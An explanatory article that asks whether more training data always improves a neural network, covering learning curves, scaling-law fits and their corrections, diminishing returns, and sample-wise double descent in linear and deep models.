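# Does more training data always improve a neural network?

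## What does it mean for more data to help?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or the opening of a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. The output depends on a large set of numbers called the network's parameters. A training algorithm adjusts these a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples, called the training data.

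Larger training sets have usually produced better networks, which is why language model developers gather trillions of words of web text. But each addition tends to help less than the one before, and some make the network worse. Whether a particular addition helps depends on what the new data contains and what else changes along with it. Much of the apparent disagreement among published results comes from these other changes.

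### A small network and its vocabulary

Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, trained a network small enough to serve as a running example. It is a language model, which takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training text consists of news articles from 27 US publications, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens. The full set has 131,072 sequences, or about 134 million tokens counting the padding that fills out short articles. Training adjusts about 2.4 million parameters. The rest of the network comes from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and stays fixed.

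At each training step, the algorithm takes 16 sequences, compares the network's probabilities with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the parameters to make those tokens more probable. An epoch is one pass through the whole set, which takes 8,192 steps. Wiegand and colleagues ran 150 epochs, so their network processed about 20 billion tokens from only 134 million tokens of unique data. Compute is the total arithmetic done in training. For an ordinary language model, in which training adjusts all the parameters, it is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens processed, including repeats. Doubling the epochs therefore doubles the compute without adding unique data.

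The researchers measured the result on 20,000 sequences held out of training. The network's loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The test loss is the average over all the held-out tokens, and lower is better.

Held-out data matters because a network can reduce its loss on the training set by memorising quirks of that set, such as a misprint or the wording of one article. The network is overfitting when this makes its test loss worse. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports overfitting in 300-million-parameter language models trained on only 200 million tokens of web text. Extra epochs lowered the loss on held-out text at first, then raised it. Regularisation is any method that discourages a network from fitting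 noise. The usual one for language models is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at every step, so only patterns that recur in the data can keep them large.

Most large models are pretrained on very broad data and then fine-tuned on narrower data. For example, one might pretrain the newspaper network on all its articles and then fine-tune it on a few thousand court reports. "More data" can mean more data for either stage, and an addition that improves the pretrained model doesn't necessarily improve the deployed model.

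### The learning curve

A learning curve plots test loss, or error, against the amount of training data. Neural-network papers often use the same name for a plot of a single network's loss during training. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, call that second plot a training curve.

They define the learning curve in two stages. Let x be an input, y the correct output, and P the probability distribution that generates such pairs. For a trained network h and a loss function L, the expected risk is the average loss over everything P can produce:

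R(h) = E[ L(y, h(x)) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

The test loss is an estimate of this quantity from a finite sample. Now let Sₙ be a training set of n examples drawn independently from P, and let A be the training procedure, so that A(Sₙ) is the network that comes out. Take one training set at each size, plot R(A(Sₙ)) against n, and the result is an individual learning curve. The expected learning curve averages once more, over all the training sets of size n that one might have drawn:

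C(n) = E[ R(A(Sₙ)) ], with Sₙ drawn from P.

An individual curve can rise by chance. Wiegand and colleagues repeated the first epoch of training with five random seeds for most training-set sizes. With 2,048 sequences, the network correctly predicted an average of 5.74% of held-out tokens, with a standard deviation of 1.20 points. With 4,096 sequences, the average was 7.13% and the standard deviation was 0.27 points. A run one standard deviation above average on the smaller set (6.94%) therefore beats a run one standard deviation below average on the larger set (6.86%). From those two runs alone, more data would appear to hurt. The usual remedy is to average the results over several training sets of each size, which estimates C(n).

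Averaging does not remove every rise. In *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, Loog and Viering (2022) describe a learner that has to predict flips of a fair coin. Before it has any data, it gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, which is correct, and its expected loss is ln 2, or 0.693. After one flip, the standard Bayesian update from a uniform prior moves it to 2/3 for the side that came up and 1/3 for the other. Its expected loss on the next flip is then ½ ln(3/2) + ½ ln 3, or about 0.752. This loss is the same whichever side came up, so the average over possible first flips rises too. The expected loss settles back towards 0.693 only with many more flips.

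The learner's initial estimate was already correct, so the first flip could only make it worse. More flips do help on average across coins when every possible bias is equally likely. A learner can therefore be well designed for a range of problems and still get worse with more data on one of them.

### Curves that flatten and curves that rise

Diminishing returns are easily confused with negative returns. With diminishing returns, the network's loss on new data keeps falling, but each additional thousand examples lowers it by less than the previous thousand did, so at some point more data may not be worth paying for. With negative returns, additional examples raise the loss on new data, so it would be better to leave them out even if they were free.

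The newspaper network is an example of the first. Wiegand and colleagues trained it on sets that doubled in size from 128 sequences to 131,072, each containing the previous one. The network reached 80% of its full-set accuracy with about 7% of the data, 90% with about 29%, and 95% with 56%. The remaining 44% of the data added the last 5% of that accuracy and accounted for about half of the training cost.

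Many researchers long assumed that, at worst, performance would level off as data was added. Loog and Viering list eight works that state or assume that performance improves with more data. One is *Pattern Classification*, the textbook by Duda, Hart and Stork, which says that for many real-world problems the error falls monotonically, meaning it never rises. Another work describes the belief as conventional wisdom, and a third as widely accepted. When Loog, Viering and a colleague published counterexamples in 2019, the conference's summary of the reviews called the belief "folk wisdom". Loog and Viering concede that their impression of the field is partly anecdotal. They also report that practitioners tended to dismiss the counterexamples as artificial, and they reply that nobody had really checked.

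Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, measured learning curves on tabular data for 28 learning algorithms, most of them not neural networks, with 25 repeats at each training-set size. They call a curve well-behaved if it is monotone, meaning that error never rises with more data, and also convex, which is the formal version of diminishing returns. On 72 curated datasets, about 14% of the curves broke at least one of these conditions, counting only statistically significant violations. That figure overstates how often more data hurt, because a curve that stays flat and then suddenly improves also fails to be convex. Error rose significantly somewhere in about 11% of the curves.

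Before Yan and colleagues standardised the inputs, 27.9% of the curves for simple neural networks were ill-behaved, which was worse than average. Standardising, which rescales each column of the table to a common mean and spread, removed most of the problem. It is routine practice, so the 27.9% is due more to careless preparation than to neural networks themselves. Yan and colleagues also left every algorithm at its default settings, and do not know how many of the remaining rises in error would remain after tuning. Still, rising curves do occur on real data, and not all of them are accidents of sampling. Some are temporary peaks in error that subside as more data is added.

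### More data, compared with what?

In the definition of C(n), A can stand for almost any way of training. People use "more data" to describe at least six different comparisons.

| What grows | What stays fixed | With the newspaper network |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from the same source | The training procedure | Add articles from the same 27 publications and change no settings |
| Examples from the same source | Only the rule for choosing settings | Add the articles, then search again for the best settings |
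| Examples from another source | The test data | Add recipes or forum posts and still test on news |
| Passes over old data | The unique data | Run 300 epochs instead of 150 |
| The dataset | Compute | Add articles and make fewer passes over each |
| The dataset | Nothing; compute is unlimited | Give each dataset whatever model size and training length suit it best |

Even the first row is ambiguous. The number of epochs was fixed, so the largest newspaper set received 1,024 times as many training steps as the smallest, and part of its advantage came from longer training. When Wiegand and colleagues reran the comparison with the number of steps fixed, accuracy still rose at first as the sets grew, but the largest sets no longer brought a consistent gain.

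The best settings can depend strongly on the amount of data, so Viering and Loog recommend a new search at every training-set size. Without one, loss may rise only because the settings no longer fit. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied the size of the model and kept the data at 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together for each model, the loss fell steadily with size, and the best weight decay for the largest model was 3.2.

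The formula doesn't cover the third and fourth rows. C(n) assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution P, and data from an outside source breaks that assumption. Extra passes change only A and leave n the same.

The last two rows are the ones that people most often confuse. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, write the value of a dataset D with compute unlimited as

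L*(D) = min over M and N of ℓ(A(D, M, N)),

where M is the number of parameters, N the length of training and ℓ the test loss. The equal-compute version takes the same minimum but allows only those M and N whose product fits the budget. In practice nobody reaches the unlimited case; Mohri and colleagues raise M and N until the gains level off or their own compute runs out. Nor does unlimited compute guarantee that more data helps. The minimum runs over model size and training length and does not allow the trainer to throw examples away, so bad data can still do damage.

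The case of unlimited compute has practical relevance. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the stock of web text grows by about 3%. If that continues, the amount of text will become a tighter limit than compute.

The two comparisons can give opposite results. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs, and on a random half of it. The networks learn without labels, by matching the output of a slowly changing "teacher" network on altered versions of the same picture. Equal compute here means an equal number of image presentations, including repeats. At 20 million presentations, networks trained on the half set scored 0.93 percentage points higher on average across a range of classification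 tasks. They scored 4.65 points lower at 100 million and 4.56 points lower at 400 million. Whether the other half of ImageNet appeared useful therefore depended on the compute budget. Each setting was run only once, so a different random seed might well erase the 0.93-point lead, though the deficits at the larger budgets are harder to attribute to chance.

Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) made both comparisons in *Curió-Edu 7B*, while adapting existing language models to Portuguese. Their small dataset was 10 billion tokens of educational text, which they trained on twice. A model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 0.7 points higher on a Portuguese benchmark with this dataset than with a random 20 billion tokens of general web text. But it scored 0.7 points lower with the small dataset than with 100 billion tokens of general text, which took five times the compute. These margins are also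 small. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the educational text gave the higher score in both comparisons.

A larger training budget doesn't always favour the larger set either. Barseghyan and colleagues repeated their experiment on 51 million satellite images, many of them near-duplicates, and a random 1.5% of the images beat the full collection at every budget from 50 million presentations to 400 million. The lead rose from 3.11 points at 200 million to 3.57 at 400 million. However, they used the same training settings for every subset size, so this comparison belongs in the first row of the table as well as the fifth, and retuning for the full collection might narrow the gap.

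Differences in compute budget reconcile two seemingly contradictory results on web text. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that, at equal compute, up to ten passes over a heavily filtered dataset can beat one pass over a more loosely filtered superset ten times its size. Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text goes from worst to best as compute grows.

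## How much does each extra example help when the data is good and plentiful?

The simplest case is a language model that trains on fresh text from a single source and never meets the same passage twice. Researchers usually describe its test loss with a formula of three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The rest are positive constants, which researchers find by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting the formula to the final losses. The last two terms are power laws, so doubling D always shrinks B/D^b by the same fraction.

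E is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a predictor that knew the true probability of every next token would have an average loss above zero, just as nobody can average below 0.693 on flips of a fair coin. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, because even the best setting of N parameters misses some regularities of the language. B/D^b is the loss added by finite training, because the model has taken a limited number of steps on a limited sample. This reading of the terms comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the Chinchilla model that made the formula standard.

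More data shrinks only B/D^b, so the loss can never fall below E + A/N^a. A model is data-limited when B/D^b is large. As its loss nears that minimum, it becomes model-limited, and more data won't help much unless the model also has more parameters. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reports that a speech recognition network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. One with 87 million stayed close to the trend up to much larger datasets.

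Because B and b are positive, the formula predicts a lower loss with every added token, even when the added data would do harm. A good fit is therefore not evidence that added data is never harmful. The formula also assumes that the model sees each token only once. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) is one of several works that extend it to repeated data.

### Where the constants come from

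Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Earlier theory mostly predicted that error would fall as n^−0.5 or n^−1, where n is the number of examples, but they measured exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. For word-level language models the exponent was about −0.066, so doubling the data cut the loss by only 4%. Two different architectures gave almost the same exponent. In their tests, a better design lowered the error but did not make it fall faster as data was added.

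Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss of large models fell about 6% with each doubling of the training data (as D^−0.095, where D is the number of tokens). They advised putting most additional compute into larger models, with about 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens for ten times the compute. Many developers built models this way. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

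Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment and is normally lowered on a schedule during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule length for all their runs, which made short runs look worse than necessary. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

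Their published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. These turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a published chart by reading off the position and colour of each dot, then fitted the formula again. They obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The Chinchilla team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The paper had also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The corrected constants mostly support the paper's practical advice. They imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The original constants implied about 70, which didn't match that ratio or the results of the team's two other methods.

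The exponents 0.095 and 0.37 conflict less than they seem to because they describe different quantities. Kaplan and colleagues fitted 0.095 to the whole loss, with no irreducible term, whereas b, 0.37, describes only the part of the loss that more data can remove. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) that leaving out the irreducible term, E, makes the fitted exponents far too small. When a very large model's training data doubles from 2 to 4 billion tokens, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that total loss will fall by about 7%, close to the 6% predicted by Kaplan and colleagues' formula.

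### What a doubling buys

With b = 0.28, doubling the data removes about 18% of the data term (1 − 2^−0.28), and halving the term takes about 12 times the data (2^(1/0.28)). With b = 0.37, the figures are about 23% and 6.5 times. The total loss falls by a much smaller percentage, because the other two terms don't change. The corrected constants give the following for a model with one billion parameters, whose model term is 0.357.

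| Training tokens | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 200 billion | 0.153 | 2.328 |
| 2 trillion | 0.066 | 2.240 |
| 20 trillion | 0.028 | 2.203 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.174 |

Going from 20 billion to 200 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.20, but the next 1.8 trillion tokens lower it by only 0.09. Each extra token lowers the loss by the slope of the curve, b·B/D^(1+b), so a token added to a dataset ten times as large lowers it only about 1/23 as much.

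Using compute to train a larger model can reduce loss more than using it to train on more data. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes the same compute as training one with 1 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. The formula gives the larger model a loss of 2.131, which the smaller model could not reach even with unlimited text.

The best split of a fixed compute budget follows from the same formula. Compute is roughly 6ND, so 1% more tokens means about 1% fewer parameters. That change lowers the data term by b% of its value and raises the model term by a% of its value, and the best split is where the two effects cancel:

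a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b.

Since a and b are nearly equal, the two terms should be nearly equal too, as they are in the first row of the table, at 20 tokens per parameter. Beyond that ratio, more data still lowers the loss, but it is no longer the most compute-efficient way to do so in training. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers train small models far past 20 tokens per parameter because a small model takes little compute to run afterwards.

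### How well anyone knows the constants

The lower rows of the table are only rough estimates, since the constants were fitted to runs of at most about 500 billion tokens. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call the three-term formula "arguably the most popular" choice, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) fits it to models of chemistry. But *Ambiguous Fits* also shows that the data can leave the formula's constants poorly determined. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four sets of training runs from the literature and looked for constants that fitted each set at least as well as those found by the standard method. They then extrapolated to 300 times the largest run's compute. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of that spread comes from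 imperfect fitting, but on synthetic data the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

The formula itself may also need changing. At Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested it on two large grids of runs, one called Farseer and one of their own. Inside the range of the experiments it was accurate to about 0.8% on average. It did worse where a model was very large for its data or very small for it. Their alternative adds one constant, k:

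L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E.

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula, in which an extra token helps large and small models equally. When k is below 1, an extra token helps a large model more than a small one. Their fits gave k between 0.31 and 0.45. On their own grid, the new formula cut the error for the largest held-out runs from 5.2% to 0.7%, but on Farseer the error hardly changed (2.5% to 2.3%). On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1, and the two formulas did about equally well.

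| Fit of the three-term formula | E | b | Removed by doubling the data | Data needed to halve the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.28 | 18% | 12 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.37 | 23% | 6.5 times |
| Videau and colleagues, own grid | 1.75 | 0.31 | 19% | 9 times |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer | 0.45 | 0.24 | 15% | 18 times |

The constants depend on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so one shouldn't carry them from one project to another. E is especially uncertain. When Videau and colleagues switched to their own formula, E fell from 0.45 to 0.03 on Farseer, and the fit was no less accurate. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so they could not distinguish a constant floor from a term still slowly falling. They therefore do not conclude from the low value that text is almost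 perfectly predictable.

### Why the returns fall

One explanation for why extra examples help less over time is that some patterns are much rarer than others. In the newspaper data of the running example, phrases such as "police said" would appear constantly, while the name of a particular county's water board might appear twice. A new batch of articles therefore mostly repeats what the network has already learned and adds only a few rare patterns.

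Skewed pattern frequencies can produce a power law. Suppose that the k-th most common pattern occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.5, that a model learns a pattern after seeing it a fixed number of times, and that every unlearned pattern adds the same loss whenever it appears. With eight times the data, the model then learns four times as many patterns, but the new ones are rarer, so the remaining loss only halves, which corresponds to b = 1/3. Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory of this kind in 2023. Skewed frequencies can't be the only cause, because Barkeshli and colleagues also found power laws in artificial data without them, such as random walks on graphs.

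In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) offer a different account, in which more data lets a model use words from further back. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β. A sample of D tokens estimates that link with an error of about D^−1/2, so links beyond a certain distance are too weak to detect. The greatest usable distance therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)). If the uncertainty about the next token falls as n^−γ when the model can use n earlier tokens, the loss should fall as D^(−γ/(2β)).

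Both exponents can be measured. For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which predicts a learning-curve exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The learning curves of small language models matched both predictions, and Cagnetta and colleagues tuned nothing to get this match. With the TinyStories values, ten times as much data lets a model use only about 3.7 times as much context. The experiments covered distances only up to a few tens of tokens, so it is unclear whether the account holds for models that read hundreds of thousands of tokens at once.

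### Rare concepts

If the patterns left to learn are rare, a model should do worst on concepts that rarely appear in its training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, tested this on 34 models that match images with captions or generate images from text. They took 4,029 concepts, such as goldfish and brushing teeth, from standard tests and counted the training examples in which each concept appeared in both the image and the caption. Performance on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of that count, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

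The trend held when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million, which suggests it isn't simply due to common concepts having more near-copies of the test images in the training data. It also appeared in wholly synthetic data. But most of this evidence compares different concepts within one dataset, and common concepts may be easier in other ways. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. Increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words, with model size unchanged, improved language models' handling of rare words.

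For factual knowledge, the size of the model also matters. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy rose by about 0.08 for every tenfold increase in the number of published works on a topic. It rose by 0.22 to 0.24 for every tenfold increase in parameters in three of the four model families they compared. The number of published works is only a proxy for what the models trained on. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, so the gains were uneven. A small model asked about an obscure topic invents references, and somewhat more data on the topic barely changes that.

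Extra data can help more on some tasks than on others, and an average can hide the difference. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares training on sets of 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs, with each model seeing 100 billion examples in total, including repeats. For the largest model, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 70.4% to 74.4% and then to 75.1%. On a test of locating photographs from Dollar Street, a collection of household scenes from around the world, it rose from 35.4% to 40.9% and then to 46.3%. Judged by ImageNet alone, the last 90 billion pairs would have seemed to add almost nothing.

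### Does a slightly lower loss matter?

Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. The corrected formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. A better training algorithm may account for some of that gain. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on some piece of knowledge, and training raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 50%. The average loss falls by only 0.004, but the model now often gets the answer right.

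A model's loss can also fall without its answers improving. The model may get better at predicting punctuation, or raise the probability of a correct answer from 10% to 30% while still preferring a wrong one. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every collection of text in one large test suite, but did worse on 4 of MMLU's 57 subjects, including formal logic and econometrics.

Recent evidence suggests that loss predicts average performance better than performance on any single task. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), average scores over several benchmarks fall on one curve when plotted against loss on held-out text, across model sizes and several ways of stretching a limited dataset. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on individual tasks is much noisier, particularly for small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025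 finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. It also reviews evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even when their sizes and architectures differ. Someone who adds a new kind of text no longer meets the same-data condition and may need to test the tasks directly.

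## Can more data of the same kind make a network worse?

Unlike the three-term formula, a real learning curve can rise even when every new example comes from the same source as the old ones. The best-understood rise is a peak in test error near the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model can only just fit all its training examples. As the training set grows, the error falls, rises to this peak and then falls again, a pattern researchers call sample-wise double descent. It also occurs in models far simpler than neural networks, where the cause is easier to see.

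### The peak in a linear model

*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) analyses a model that predicts a number y from d inputs by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. The true y is computed the same way, with unknown weights β, plus random noise of standard deviation s. Each input is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Training starts with every weight at zero and follows gradient descent until the squared error on the n training examples stops falling.

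With fewer examples than weights (n < d), many settings of the weights fit every example exactly, including the noise. Gradient descent finds the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. With more examples than weights, no setting fits them all exactly, and training finds the one with the smallest total error. The interpolation threshold is therefore at n = d.

The excess risk is the expected squared error on new data, minus the s² that no model could avoid. With inputs of this kind, it equals the squared distance between the learned weights and β. When d is large, it is approximately

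(1 − n/d)·|β|² + s²·n/(d − n) for n < d,

s²·d/(n − d) for n > d,

where |β|² is the sum of the squared true weights.

The first term is the error from the signal the model misses. The training inputs cover only n of the d directions, and the learned weights stay at zero in the others. This term shrinks steadily as n grows. The second term is the error from fitting noise, and it grows without limit as n approaches d. With d = 1,000, s = 0.1 and |β| = 1, the formulas give the following:

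| Examples (n) | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With 990 examples, the model is no better than an untrained one that always predicts zero. Before the peak, the excess risk is lowest at n = d(1 − s/|β|), which is 900 examples here, and it does not fall below that level again until n is about 1,053. Adding 90 examples to the 900 would raise the excess risk fivefold, but adding 1,100 would cut it by about 95%.

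Large weights cause the damage near the threshold. Suppose a model has two inputs and both true weights are 1. The first example has inputs (1, 0) and noise of +0.1, so its output is 1.1. The smallest weights that fit it are (1.1, 0), at a squared distance of 1.01 from the true weights. The second example has inputs (1, 0.1) and noise of −0.1, so its output is 1.0. Only the weights (1.1, −1) fit both examples, and their squared distance from the true weights is 4.01. The two examples have nearly identical inputs, so fitting the difference in their outputs requires a large weight on the second input, the only one that differs. A third example, with inputs (0, 1), no noise and an output of 1, makes an exact fit impossible. The weights with the smallest total squared error are then about (1.00, 0.99), close to the true weights.

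The same thing happens with d = 1,000 inputs. A new example has a squared length of about d, but after n examples, only about d − n of that lies in new directions. At n = 990, that is 1%. The model has to use this 1% to fit the new example's noise, which takes large weights. When n is much smaller than d, most of the squared length lies in new directions, so fitting the noise takes smaller weights. The model can no longer fit every example exactly when n is much larger than d, and the noise mostly averages out.

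The peak is older than deep learning. Loog and Viering trace it to 1989, when researchers observed it in a version of Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical classification method. It still appears on real data. In tests by Yan and colleagues on tabular data without standardised inputs, 37.7% of the curves for linear discriminant analysis were ill-behaved, compared with 1.5% for decision trees, although not all of the violations were peaks.

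### Effective model complexity

In the linear model, the threshold is simply the number of weights. A neural network's threshold also depends on how long the network trains and on how hard the labels are to fit. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, therefore defined the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure T as the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error:

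EMC(T) = max { n : E[ Error_S(T(S)) ] ≤ ε }.

Here S is a random training set of n examples, Error_S is the average error on that set, and ε is a small tolerance. The paper sets ε to 0.1 and acknowledges having no principled way to choose it.

T covers the whole training procedure, including the architecture, the number of steps and any regularisation. Widening the network or training it for longer raises EMC. Wrong labels lower it because the network has to memorise them one by one. Data augmentation also lowers it, because the network has to fit randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image.

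Under the hypothesis, raising a network's EMC should lower its test error if the EMC is well below or well above n, the number of training examples. If the two are about equal, raising the EMC may help or hurt. Adding data raises n without changing the EMC. A network with an EMC of 10,000 fits 2,000 examples easily, can just fit 10,000, and cannot fit 50,000. The hypothesis is informal because it does not define "well below" or "about equal". The width of the range where raising the EMC may hurt also varies with the data and the training procedure, in ways that nobody fully understands.

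### Image and translation networks

To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer image networks of many widths on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first replaced 10% or 20% of the labels with random wrong ones. More data lowered the error overall, but it also moved the peak towards wider networks, since fitting a larger set takes a higher EMC. For a range of medium widths these two effects cancelled out, so training on two or four times as many images did not lower the error. Networks much narrower or wider than these did improve.

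In translation, the shift was large enough to make some models worse. The researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to translate between German and English using transcripts of TED talks. At some model sizes, those trained on 18,000 sentences had a higher test loss than those trained on 4,000. Every model trained for 80,000 steps, so those with more data made fewer passes over each sentence. Under the paper's hypothesis, longer training would have raised the EMC and might have moved these models past the peak. The result therefore applies to adding data under a fixed procedure, the first row of the earlier comparison table.

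Label noise made the peaks higher. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the networks typically showed only a plateau, which grew into a peak as the researchers added wrong labels. But peaks also appeared without added noise, both on the translation data and, as network size grew, for some networks on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that noise matters because the model cannot capture it as a pattern. In their view, labels produced by a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn would have the same effect, even though they contain no randomness. The linear model fits this argument, since it has exactly the right form and its peak disappears when s = 0.

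The networks also trained for far longer than most practitioners would choose, up to 4,000 epochs for some image networks, and most of the experiments used no weight decay. Training to completion makes a network fit the wrong labels along with the right ones. The usual precaution is early stopping, which ends training when the error on held-out data is lowest. Nakkiran and colleagues never saw more data hurt when they used the best stopping point for each run, though they knew of no reason why it could not. In one of their settings, CIFAR-100 with correct labels, test error still peaked as model size increased, even with early stopping.

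Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks also helped considerably near the threshold. Averaging mainly removes errors that differ between runs, so this result supports the idea that networks there are unusually sensitive to noise.

### Tuned regularisation

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, returned to the linear model and added a penalty on large weights. Training now minimises

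(squared error on the training set) + λ·(sum of squared weights).

This is ridge regression, the linear counterpart of weight decay. They proved that with the best λ the expected risk never rises when n grows by one. The proof covers every n and d, including small ones. The best λ is d·s²/|β|², whatever the number of examples, and the excess risk is then the average of

Σ s²/(γᵢ² + λ).

The sum has d terms. The numbers γᵢ (the singular values of the table of training inputs) measure how strongly the examples cover each direction. Adding an example never reduces any γᵢ, so no term in the sum can grow.

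In the example with 1,000 inputs, the best λ is 10. With this penalty, a large-d approximation of the sum gives an excess risk of about 0.15 at 900 examples, 0.10 at 990 and 0.09 at 1,010. Without the penalty, the figures were 0.19, 1.00 and 1.00. At 500 or 2,000 examples, the penalty makes almost no difference.

The proof assumes that the noise has the same size for every input, and the paper gives a counterexample where it doesn't. In 98% of examples, the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the output is always 1. In the other 2%, the first input is 0, the second is 1, and the output is +20 or −20 at random. With the best λ for each training set size, the expected risk is below 8.157 after one example and above 8.179 after two. A single λ cannot give the first weight the light penalty it needs and the second weight the heavy one it needs, and a training set of two examples is more likely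 to contain both kinds of example.

The proof also assumes that the inputs are independent and vary on the same scale. With 15 inputs of variance 10 and 15 of variance 1, the unpenalised model's error peaked twice, near 15 and 30 examples. Tuning λ removed both peaks, but this was shown only in simulation, and the best λ now depended on n. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues conjectured that tuned ridge regression never gets worse with more data for normally distributed inputs of any scale. Patil and Du later proved a result of this kind in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (2023), though only in the limit where n and d grow large together. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) shows the effect on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The error of tuned ridge regression fell steadily as the training set grew from 25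 to 200 images.

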